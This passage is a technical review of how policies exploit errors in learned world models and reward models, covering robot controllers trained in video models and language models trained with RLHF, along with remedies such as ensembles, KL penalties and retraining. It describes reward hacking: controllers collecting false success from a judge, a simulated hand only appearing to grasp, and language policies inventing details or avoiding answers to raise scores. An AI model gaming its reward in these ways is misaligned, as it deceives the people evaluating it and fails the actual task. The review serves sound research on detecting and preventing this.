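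The phrase "model exploitation" probably became common around 2018 and 2019. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits it to Ha and Schmidhuber and to Janner and colleagues. Spieler and Behnke (2026) use it as a heading in *Dream-MPC* and cite another paper from 2018. The newer name emphasizes the optimizer's use of the model's error rather than the error itself. Atkeson had already described this use in 1997.

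### The remedies in 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches short rollouts from real states as a practical method. According to the book, training often uses 5 to 20 times as much model-generated data as real data once the model is reliable enough, but the real data remain essential for limiting the effect of the model's errors.

Dream-MPC combines several of the remedies in one planner. At each time step, a trained controller proposes five short action sequences, and the program improves each with one step along the model's gradient. The machine performs the first action of the best sequence, and then the program plans again. In its main version, the planner looks only three steps ahead and relies on learned value estimates for everything after that. It also subtracts a penalty when the value networks in its ensemble disagree.

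Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum with a single motor. They used a version with a different world model, a 15-step horizon and no uncertainty penalty. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, they found the differences "quite small" and concluded that the controller may not have been exploiting the model. They suggested that the short horizon and constant replanning helped, and acknowledged that models of other tasks might be less accurate. The result shows that predicted and actual returns don't always differ greatly, even without a penalty. But this task has only one action variable, so an optimizer has fewer errors to find than it would when controlling a humanoid with dozens of action variables.

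Their tests of the penalty gave mixed results. Removing it from Dream-MPC made little difference on three of four tasks and raised the success rate on the fourth, pressing a button, from 67 to 100 percent. Adding it to TD-MPC2, an existing planner that searches through hundreds of random action sequences, lowered the average score in all three groups of tasks. On the humanoid tasks the average fell from 761 to 166, mostly because the score for reaching a point with one hand dropped from 5,037 to 399.

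The penalty's formula may explain that drop. It multiplies the average of the value estimates by their standard deviation, and both grow in proportion to the rewards. Doubling all the rewards would therefore double the predicted return but quadruple the penalty. Scores on the reaching task were far higher than on the other humanoid tasks, so the same setting may have penalized reaching much more heavily.

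Disagreement between the value networks was still a useful warning sign. In a running task with a simulated dog that had 38 action variables, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns. The rank correlation was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on how the program chose its actions. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the error in the value estimates (0.46 to 0.68), so some large errors occurred where the networks agreed.

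## Robots trained inside learned video models

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model imitated one level of a video game. By 2026, world models could generate camera images of a real robot's surroundings, and several research groups were training robot controllers inside them. Many of these controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A VLA first learns by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can then improve it, but on a real robot someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt.

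A rollout inside a video model starts from a recorded camera image, so nothing has to be reset. The controller outputs a short sequence of actions (often eight), the model generates the frames that should follow, and the controller chooses its next actions based on the last of those frames. Errors compound as in any other rollout, but each frame may still look realistic. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, and warn that reinforcement learning rewards a controller for exploiting such mismatches.

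### A second network that judges success

A simulator can check whether a cup is on a plate, but a generated video contains only images, so a second learned network usually determines whether the robot has succeeded. Jiang and colleagues trained a small image classifier for this and gave a reward of 1 when its estimated probability of success was at least 0.5. They also tried a larger vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10. Controllers trained with the larger model learned faster at first but ended up about as good as those trained with the classifier, and rollouts took about three times as long.

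A controller can also exploit the judge's mistakes, even if every frame is accurate. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model as the judge without training it for the task. In a nut-assembly task, the judge often reported success before the robot had finished, and the controller learned to collect these false rewards without ever completing the task. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes the same problem when the video model is optimized for a judge's approval. Some of its videos got high scores although the robot in them failed. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses one network to predict both the frames and the success signal, and focuses especially on attempts that almost succeed.

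Many of these methods score each rollout against others from the same starting image, an approach called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of, say, eight rollouts, the program computes

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The program then makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some errors cancel in the advantage formula. If the judge adds the same amount to all eight scores, the advantages stay the same, but errors in the ranking do not cancel. Suppose two of the eight rollouts would really succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the model wrongly shows one of the failures as a success, its advantage rises to 1.29, and the program reinforces actions that don't work.

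### The box that jumped into the hand

The clearest examples of exploitation on a robot come from Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. They trained controllers from scratch inside a world model, without demonstrations to imitate. In their hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The controller received camera images and issued 19 commands ten times a second, for the waist, arms and hands. (The real robot ignored the commands for its left arm.)

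The world model had 1.4 billion parameters and first learned from 16.5 hours of "play", in which the real robot moved in varied ways without a set task. The network's reward head, trained on a person's labels, estimated from each frame whether the robot was doing the task.

Controllers trained in this model learned at least two ways to get the reward without grasping the box. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

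The paper doesn't explain why the model made these errors. One plausible reason is that the hand in the play data was rarely in a lifting pose unless it was holding the box, so the model learned to associate the pose with holding the box. The data in the earlier example had the same weakness, because the action always equalled the state.

To repair the model, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting controllers on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table, and recorded what happened. They then trained the model further on the play data and all the new data, replaced the reward head with a newly trained one, and optimized the controllers again. This is Ross and Bagnell's retraining loop with a much larger model. Each of the seven rounds added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final data set. People also explored the model with a virtual-reality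 headset to find regions it predicted badly, and recorded more data there.

Neither exploit worked in the repaired model in the rollouts that Amigo and colleagues show. The final controller lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. They give no success rate from before the repairs, so the size of the improvement is unknown, although a controller that relied on the box jumping into its hand almost certainly could not have lifted a real one. They also don't report whether the last round found new exploits.

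The table compares the results on the real robots with those of other methods. The tasks were lifting the box, pushing a T-shaped block into position with a robot arm, and pushing a cube into a goal with a four-legged robot.

| Controller | Push the T | Push the cube | Lift the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with both models | 9/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | – | 6/10 (cube only near the goal) | 7/10 |
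| PPO, in the same world model | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Trained with the small model alone | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

On the box task, the difference between 8 and 7 successes out of 10 could easily be chance. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards without using the model's derivatives, learned more slowly inside the model, so its low scores on the robots may not be due to exploitation. In one experiment on the cube task, however, PPO exploited the reward. Frames showing the task in progress earned a reward of 1, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. With short episodes, the PPO controller kept approaching the cube and backing away to collect the smaller reward. A better world model would not have prevented this, because the same behavior would have earned the same reward in reality.

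### Rollouts from one model, gradients from another

"Both models" in the table means that Amigo and colleagues took rollouts from the large video model and gradients from a much smaller one. Their 2025 method also separated the two, but a physics simulator generated the rollouts. They replaced the simulator because some things, such as folding a T-shirt, are very hard to simulate well.

Training used the small model because it needs less memory and time. Differentiating the large model over 16 steps takes 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds for a single starting state, while the small model takes 3.6 gigabytes and 59 milliseconds. Training used 128 starting states at a time, which would have required 128 top-end graphics processors with the large model.

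The two models represent the scene differently internally, so the small model works from the large model's images. At each step, the large model generates a frame, the small model encodes it, and the program evaluates the small model's derivatives at that encoding. The small model therefore only has to be accurate one step ahead, and it keeps training on the large model's rollouts as the controller changes.

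Nobody knows the true gradient for a real robot, so Amigo and colleagues compared their gradient with one computed through the large model. The angle between the two was about 59 degrees (cosine 0.52). It was about 70 degrees (0.35) when the small model also generated the rollouts, and about 85 degrees (0.08) before the small model had learned from the current rollouts. All three angles meet Jordan and Rumelhart's condition of less than 90 degrees, though the last only barely.

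But Jordan and Rumelhart measured their errors on the real system, whereas here the outcomes come from the large model. A better gradient helps the controller raise the reward in that model, whether by grasping the box or by making it jump.

### How much of the imagined success is real

The G1 experiment illustrates exploitation but doesn't measure it. Chang and colleagues measured it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten, treating the simulator as the real system. They trained a controller for the Object group entirely inside a video model. Its success rate rose to about 85 percent when measured with the video model and its judge, but stalled at 68.8 percent in the simulator. They report a final success rate of 77.6 percent for the same method after 300 training steps, so the gap may have narrowed later.

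A similar controller had started at 36.4 percent, so most of the imagined improvement was real. Improvement inside the model also carried over, to a lesser degree, when a real two-armed robot folded T-shirts. Training only inside the model raised its success rate from 58 to 68 percent, compared with 86 percent after training on 160 real attempts.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to mix imagined and real rollouts and to give the imagined ones less weight when they are unreliable. They replay recorded actions in the model and compute each rollout's advantage twice, as a from the imagined outcomes and as b from the real ones. The weight w that brings w · a closest to b, by least squares, is

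w = Σab / Σa²

If w is below 0.5, using the imagined advantages at full weight gives a larger error than ignoring them. On Spatial, another group of tasks, w stayed below 0.5 throughout training. A similar calculation determines how many real rollouts to collect next.

With this method, the T-shirt robot reached 84 percent success after only 44 real attempts. Each result comes from one training run and 50 test attempts, so the two-point difference from training on real attempts alone means little. On Spatial, adding simulator rollouts raised the success rate from 75.2 to 80.6 percent, and adding the weight raised it only to 81.4. Choosing which tasks to run in the simulator raised it to 85.0. The simulator rollouts, which serve as the real system here, therefore helped much more than using the weight to correct the imagined ones.

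The replay may also underestimate exploitation because it uses actions that the controller chose in response to real images. During training in the model, the controller responds to generated images, and its actions can lead the model to make further errors.

### WoVR: shorter rollouts and a refreshed model

Jiang and colleagues' WoVR keeps reinforcement learning entirely inside the video model but limits how far a rollout can go wrong. It starts some rollouts from recorded images just before the point where the controller usually fails, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach before reaching the difficult part, as with the short rollouts of Janner and colleagues. WoVR also goes through the retraining loop once, updating the video model partway through training with the improved controller's runs on the real system.

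On LIBERO, WoVR raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 percent using 2,500 simulator trajectories per group of tasks. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains inside a video model but takes neither precaution, reached 50.9 percent with the same number of trajectories. Chang and colleagues reached 68.8 percent with about 21,800 per group. This suggests that a well-timed refresh can replace many mixed-in real rollouts, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

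On real robots, WoVR raised the average success rate from 51.1 to 80.0 percent on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 15.5 to 28.9 percent on three tasks with a less precise Piper arm.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks by dividing them into stages. Each rollout starts from an image recorded at the beginning of a stage and covers only that stage, which has its own reward. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30 to 75 percent.

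Zhou and colleagues also warn that too much randomness in the actions makes hallucination worse. Random actions make the robot jitter in ways absent from the training data, so the model has to predict the results of unfamiliar movements. They instead use noise that changes smoothly over a sequence of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber had made their model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions rather than to the actions.

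### HaWMPO: less reward for hallucinated success

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, built on WoVR's video model and added a network that estimates how badly each generated clip hallucinates. To train it, they replayed recorded actions in the video model and compared the generated clips with the real ones. They combined four measures: similarity of image features, depth, motion, and image quality. The network learned to predict the combined score from the generated clip, the actions and two reference images, so it doesn't need the real clip during reinforcement learning. The program then reduces the reward:

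adjusted reward = (1 − α · H) · reward

H is the estimated hallucination, between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

At the usual setting, α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success keeps 70 percent of its reward. If a group contains two genuine successes with a reward of 1, two completely hallucinated ones with 0.7 and four failures with 0, the average is 0.425. The hallucinated successes are still above average, so the program reinforces them, but less than the genuine ones. If all the successes in a group are hallucinated to the same degree, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty.

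The results are mixed, which is unsurprising for such a mild penalty. The table shows success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks after 200 training steps.

| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 48.2 | 36.3 | 48.7 |
| WoVR without the refresh | 69.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| HaWMPO, α = 0.3 | 77.2 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |

Most of the improvement over WoVR comes from Spatial. On Goal the penalty lowered the result, though setting α = 1 raised it to 66.2 percent. The engineer therefore has to choose α for each group of tasks by testing on the real system, as with the temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment. The comparison also depends on a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2 percent on Object for their own version of WoVR without the refresh, far above the 49.6 percent that Chen and colleagues obtained.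 On a real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29, a difference too small to show that the penalty helps.

People had labelled 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one that wasn't, the hallucination detector would score the hallucinated one higher about 94 percent of the time. Image quality alone would identify the hallucinated clip only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

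However, these clips came from recorded actions. Training a controller against the detector can reward it for producing hallucinations that the detector misses, and Chen and colleagues did not test the detector on hallucinations from such a controller.

### RENEW: choosing the more realistic of two predictions

A person watching the G1's imagined rollouts would have seen at once that boxes don't jump. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to repair models with such judgments instead of new runs on the real system. They show two predictions, ask which is more physically realistic, and train the model to make the preferred one more likely. For predictions of a single step, the probability that the model assigns to preferring outcome A over outcome B is

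P(A preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p is the probability that the model gives each outcome, given the state and action that led to it. If a maze model gives a 90 percent chance of passing through a wall and a 10 percent chance of being stopped by it, this formula puts the chance of preferring the realistic outcome at 10 percent. A label in favor of the realistic outcome then produces a large correction.

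The wording of the question can affect whether people's answers reinforce the exploit. If asked which rollout does the task better, people may choose the one in which the robot goes through the wall, since it reaches the goal sooner.

Labels of this kind carry little information. The method needed about a million of them to learn small puzzle worlds from scratch and match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects labels for the states where the models in an ensemble disagree most. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the states were chosen at random. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, labels from randomly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

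In these experiments, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a program that knew the true rules, rather than human judges, to supply error-free labels. They measured prediction accuracy but did not train a controller in the repaired models, so the experiments don't show whether the repairs would reduce exploitation. A maze model that is 97.2 percent correct may still have a gap in a wall, and a single gap on the way to the goal is enough for an optimizer to exploit.

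### Coverage and the optimizer

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that hallucination is mainly a problem of poor coverage in the training data. They trained a 350-million-parameter video model, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more for testing. They describe three kinds of hallucination. The model may get the scene wrong from the start, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze it has seen. It may ignore the actions and generate the same plausible video whatever the controller does. Or it may predict an impossible event during a rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

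Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signs that need no labels:

- The program turns a predicted state into an image and encodes the image again. A large difference from the original prediction is suspicious.
- The model generates each prediction in several passes. If the result keeps changing from pass to pass, the prediction is unreliable.
- The program repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures how much the results vary.

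Once divided by the amount of motion in the scene, all three measures had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of about 9,000 rollouts. Hallucinations were concentrated where the data were sparse. Sampling every task equally during further training, instead of favoring the tasks with the most frames, improved all three measures without any new data.

This is good evidence that poor coverage explains where a model is wrong on average. But the 9,000 rollouts followed recorded actions, while an optimizer moves into sparsely covered regions where the model's predictions are too favorable. Coverage measured before optimization is therefore a weak predictor of how much an optimizer will exploit the model.

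Jiang and colleagues trained WoVR's video model on three sets of trajectories, which let them separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source. They measured the controller's average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Training data for the video model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,500 trajectories from the original controller | 75.8% |
| 2,500 trajectories from the original controller | 77.5% |
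| 1,500 from the original and 1,000 from the improved controller | 82.5% |

A thousand more trajectories of the old kind raised the success rate by 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand from the improved controller raised it by 6.7. Before the refresh, success in the model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, but the two agreed better afterward. This partly supports Hansen and Wang, because data did solve the problem, but it became clear which data was missing only after optimization had changed the controller.

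Covering everything in advance, as Brody did for the cart and pole, is not realistic for a robot like the G1. If each of its 19 commands could only go down, stay the same or go up, there would be about 1.2 billion possible actions at every step. The full 20.9-hour data set contains about 750,000 steps. A network doesn't need to see every action, because it can generalize between similar ones, but an optimizer tends to settle on actions where that generalization fails.

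Coverage also doesn't account for every error. When Jiang and colleagues started all the rollouts from the beginning of the task, small errors had more time to compound, and the 82.5 percent in the table fell to 79.7, although the video model had the same data.

Hansen and Wang's test on the ten new tasks shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to planning performance. They trained the model further on 50 trajectories per task from different sources, then planned with it using the cross-entropy method. Scores run from 0 to 1.

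| Source of the new data | Rollout quality compared with a frozen image (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for high predicted hallucination | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert controller | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| People playing | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Data from random actions improved the accuracy of the rollouts by 15 decibels, yet the planner did slightly worse than with no new data. With three test episodes per task, the drop could be chance, but the more accurate rollouts evidently did not help the planner. Data from the expert improved the rollouts by about the same amount and gave a much better plan, probably because they covered the states that a successful plan passes through. Seeking out predicted hallucinations, much as Schmidhuber's curiosity reward led agents to seek out prediction errors, gave about 90 percent of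 the expert's score without requiring an expert.

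## Language models trained against learned reward models

Like the robots trained inside video models, language models need a learned reward model, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. People choose the better of two answers, many times over, and a network learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices. The language model, which is the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

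A reward model predicts people's approval instead of the next state, but a policy can exploit its errors just as it can exploit a forward model's. Researchers usually call this over-optimization when it involves a reward model.

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score. If answer A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

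### Endless rallies in Pong

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. Meanwhile, the policy trained against the current reward predictor, and the predictor continued to train on all the comparisons so far. After 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, even though nobody had written a reward function for that task.

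In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then froze the reward predictor. The Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Human mistakes were not the cause, because a program that knew the game's true score had made the comparisons. They explain that the player reached new situations as it improved, while the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. The same distribution shift misleads controllers trained on a forward model.

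Continued labelling corrects the predictor because the new clips show the new behaviour. Once the player can keep a rally going, some comparisons will pair a clip of an endless rally with one of a point being won, and the predictor can learn which is better.

### Where the true score peaks

Measuring over-optimization in language models would take a huge number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

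They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. If the policy is ten times as likely as before to give each of its answers, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed two formulas:

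- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The slope of the best-of-n formula, α − 2βd, is then zero at d = 2.5, where the gold score peaks at 1.25. This corresponds to a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the program would find one with a higher proxy score, but the gold score would fall to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

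Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra words have stopped helping. The straight line in the earlier example with one action failed in the same way. Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the noise is normally distributed, independent of the true score and as variable as that score, half of any gain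 in the proxy score is real on average, so the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score but never fall.

### What policies learn to do for a high score

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement in the proxy score was real. They put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and computed

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

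Small policies from the open Qwen and Llama model families were trained against reward models from the same families. The policies were then asked 300 ordinary factual questions and roughly 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
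| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. The starting policies already invented details most of the time, and training against this reward model made them do so almost always. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and the policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They invented details much less often, but the Llama policy's share of correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 35 to 2 percent.

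The gold score levelled off in these runs, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a KL divergence penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their experiments.

Both reward models chose the better answer in 79.8 percent of the test pairs, but the policies trained against them learned opposite habits. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn. Jordan and Rumelhart similarly found that average prediction error was a poor guide to whether a forward model could train a controller. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes the usual accuracy measure for treating all ranking errors as equally harmful, and proposes measures that weight errors by their likely effect on training. These measures usually predict the trained policy's performance better, though the correlation can still be weak.

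Reward model errors matter most for the highest-scoring answers, because optimization selects them. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a synthetic reward that reversed the ranking of the best answers gave acceptable results at a small KL divergence, but the policy's win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough to guide training.

### Four remedies and their counterparts

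In their review of robot learning, Ibarz and colleagues recommend collecting more data where a controller exploits the model, accounting for the model's uncertainty, staying near the training data, and limiting how far errors accumulate. Each of these methods has a counterpart in work on reward models.

| Remedy | With a forward model | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Run the new controller and refit the model | Compare the new policy's answers and refit the reward model |
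| Limited departure | Keep the controller near recorded states and actions | Penalize KL divergence from the starting policy |
| Short horizon | Predict only a few steps | Reward each step separately, using an overseer's approval |
| Ensemble | Penalize disagreement about the next state | Penalize disagreement about the score |

### New comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay constant, the gold score becomes

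R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

According to this formula, the best distance and the best score both grow in proportion to k, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues warned that this might hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human feedback. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Later rounds prevented this collapse, but a little over-optimization remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third.

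The best method kept the comparisons from every round, as Ross and Bagnell's retraining loop does, and restarted the policy from its original version in each round. When the policy continued from the previous round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that the policy continues from round to round. But Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, so their result doesn't show what would happen if each round stopped near its peak.

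The benefit of new data can also fade quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model supplied new feedback between rounds. Each update brought a proxy trained only on numerical scores back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimized that proxy within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to over-optimization.

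During training, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample of answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated an answer by an unusually large amount. Without these checks, AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's in 66.6 percent of comparisons. Checking 2 percent of answers with large penalties gave 67.2 percent, and checking 20 percent with small penalties gave 71.4 percent. Chang and colleagues' robots similarly benefited when some of their rollouts came from the real system.

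### Staying near the starting policy

To limit a policy's departure, engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward of each answer:

adjusted reward = r − β · log(new probability / old probability)

This β sets the strength of the penalty and is not the constant in Gao and colleagues' formulas. Like the cap on the action in the earlier example, the penalty limits how far the optimizer moves from the data the model learned from, because the reward model was trained on answers that the starting policy was likely to give. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an expression for the loss caused by an imperfect proxy, in which the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

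Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the policy's gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. An engineer still has to choose how far the policy may diverge from the initial policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that choice to the amount of data. They prove that, with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

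σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p = 1, raising M from 1,000 to 1 million raises the second term in the minimum from 7.6 to 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore justifies about 7 more units of divergence and raises the limit on the gain by only 38 percent.

The proof assumes that the answers' rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about other answers. Real reward models generalize, but the predicted pattern also appeared in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and √M fitted much worse (0.803). Aouad and colleagues used the gold model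 to locate each peak, but it isn't available when people supply the comparisons.

Short horizons are less relevant to ordinary RLHF because the reward model scores a whole answer at once, so its errors don't compound as they do in a forward model's rollout. But a policy that acts over many steps can still learn a long strategy for getting undeserved reward. *MONA* (2025) therefore optimizes each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. This estimate replaces later rewards, much as a critic's estimate replaces the rewards beyond the end of a short rollout. The policy then has no incentive to set up a trick that brings reward later and whose purpose the overseer doesn't see. It can still exploit a mistake in the overseer's judgment of a single action.

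### Reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance.

Suppose four reward models give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give another answer 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4, so averaging selects it because of one model's mistake. Its lowest score is 3, and its penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 2. Both are below 3.5, so both cautious methods choose the second answer.

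Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with these labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over the average single reward model. The two cautious methods did not over-optimize, but the plain average did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score.

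Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen reward model and one from a Llama model. Its win rate was 61.4 percent, down from 66.6 percent with a single reward model. A penalty on long answers lowered it to 60.4 percent. Neither reward model could check facts, so taking the lower score gave no protection against false claims that both scored highly. Ensembles of forward models likewise give no protection against errors that all their members share.

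### When the source of correction is a person

A robot observes the next state after each action, and that observation can be used to correct its forward model. Correcting a reward model in the same way requires someone to judge the language model's answer. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds for each comparison. The 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the $25 spent on computing. Wang and colleagues' policies generated about 307,000 answers during training, so checking 20 percent of them would have taken about 61,000 human judgments.

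Human judgments also vary, and annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, according to Coste and colleagues. More labels partly average out random disagreement, but not a mistake that most people make. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If people prefer clips of the false grasp, more comparisons will reinforce the error. By contrast, trials on the real robot exposed the jumping box in Amigo and colleagues' world model.

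People can also misjudge answers about unfamiliar facts. Someone who doesn't check whether a study exists may prefer the answer that describes it in detail. None of the experiments with gold reward models measures this kind of error, because they treat the gold model's score as the truth. They show how far a proxy can drift from the source of its labels, but people's mistakes in judging answers can add to the harm.

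### Citations between the two fields

The researchers who trained language models may not have taken these remedies from control, even though the remedies are similar. Christiano and colleagues cite no work on controllers trained through forward models. Gao and colleagues discuss adversarial examples, overfitting and Goodhart's law (the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target), but not learned forward models. They cite earlier work on RLHF for periodically retraining the reward model.

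Coste and colleagues cite MOPO, an offline control algorithm that penalizes uncertainty, when they define their penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. They also discuss how model-based reinforcement learning uses ensembles of forward models.

More recent work draws on both fields. Bhamidipaty and colleagues repair forward models using comparisons, the usual training data for reward models. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) cites both Coste and colleagues' ensembles and the 2006 paper in which Abbeel, Quigley and Ng corrected a crude model of a radio-controlled car. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines the formal relation between model exploitation and reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting a flawed reward.

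## What can be proved about imperfect models

The size of a model's one-step errors limits how far its predicted returns can be from the actual ones. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the best-known result of this kind, the simulation lemma, for systems with a finite number of states and actions. If every reward and every transition probability in the model is close enough to its true value, then the predicted return of every policy is within ε of its actual return. "Close enough" means an error of the order of

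(ε / (N · T · G))²

where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return over T steps.

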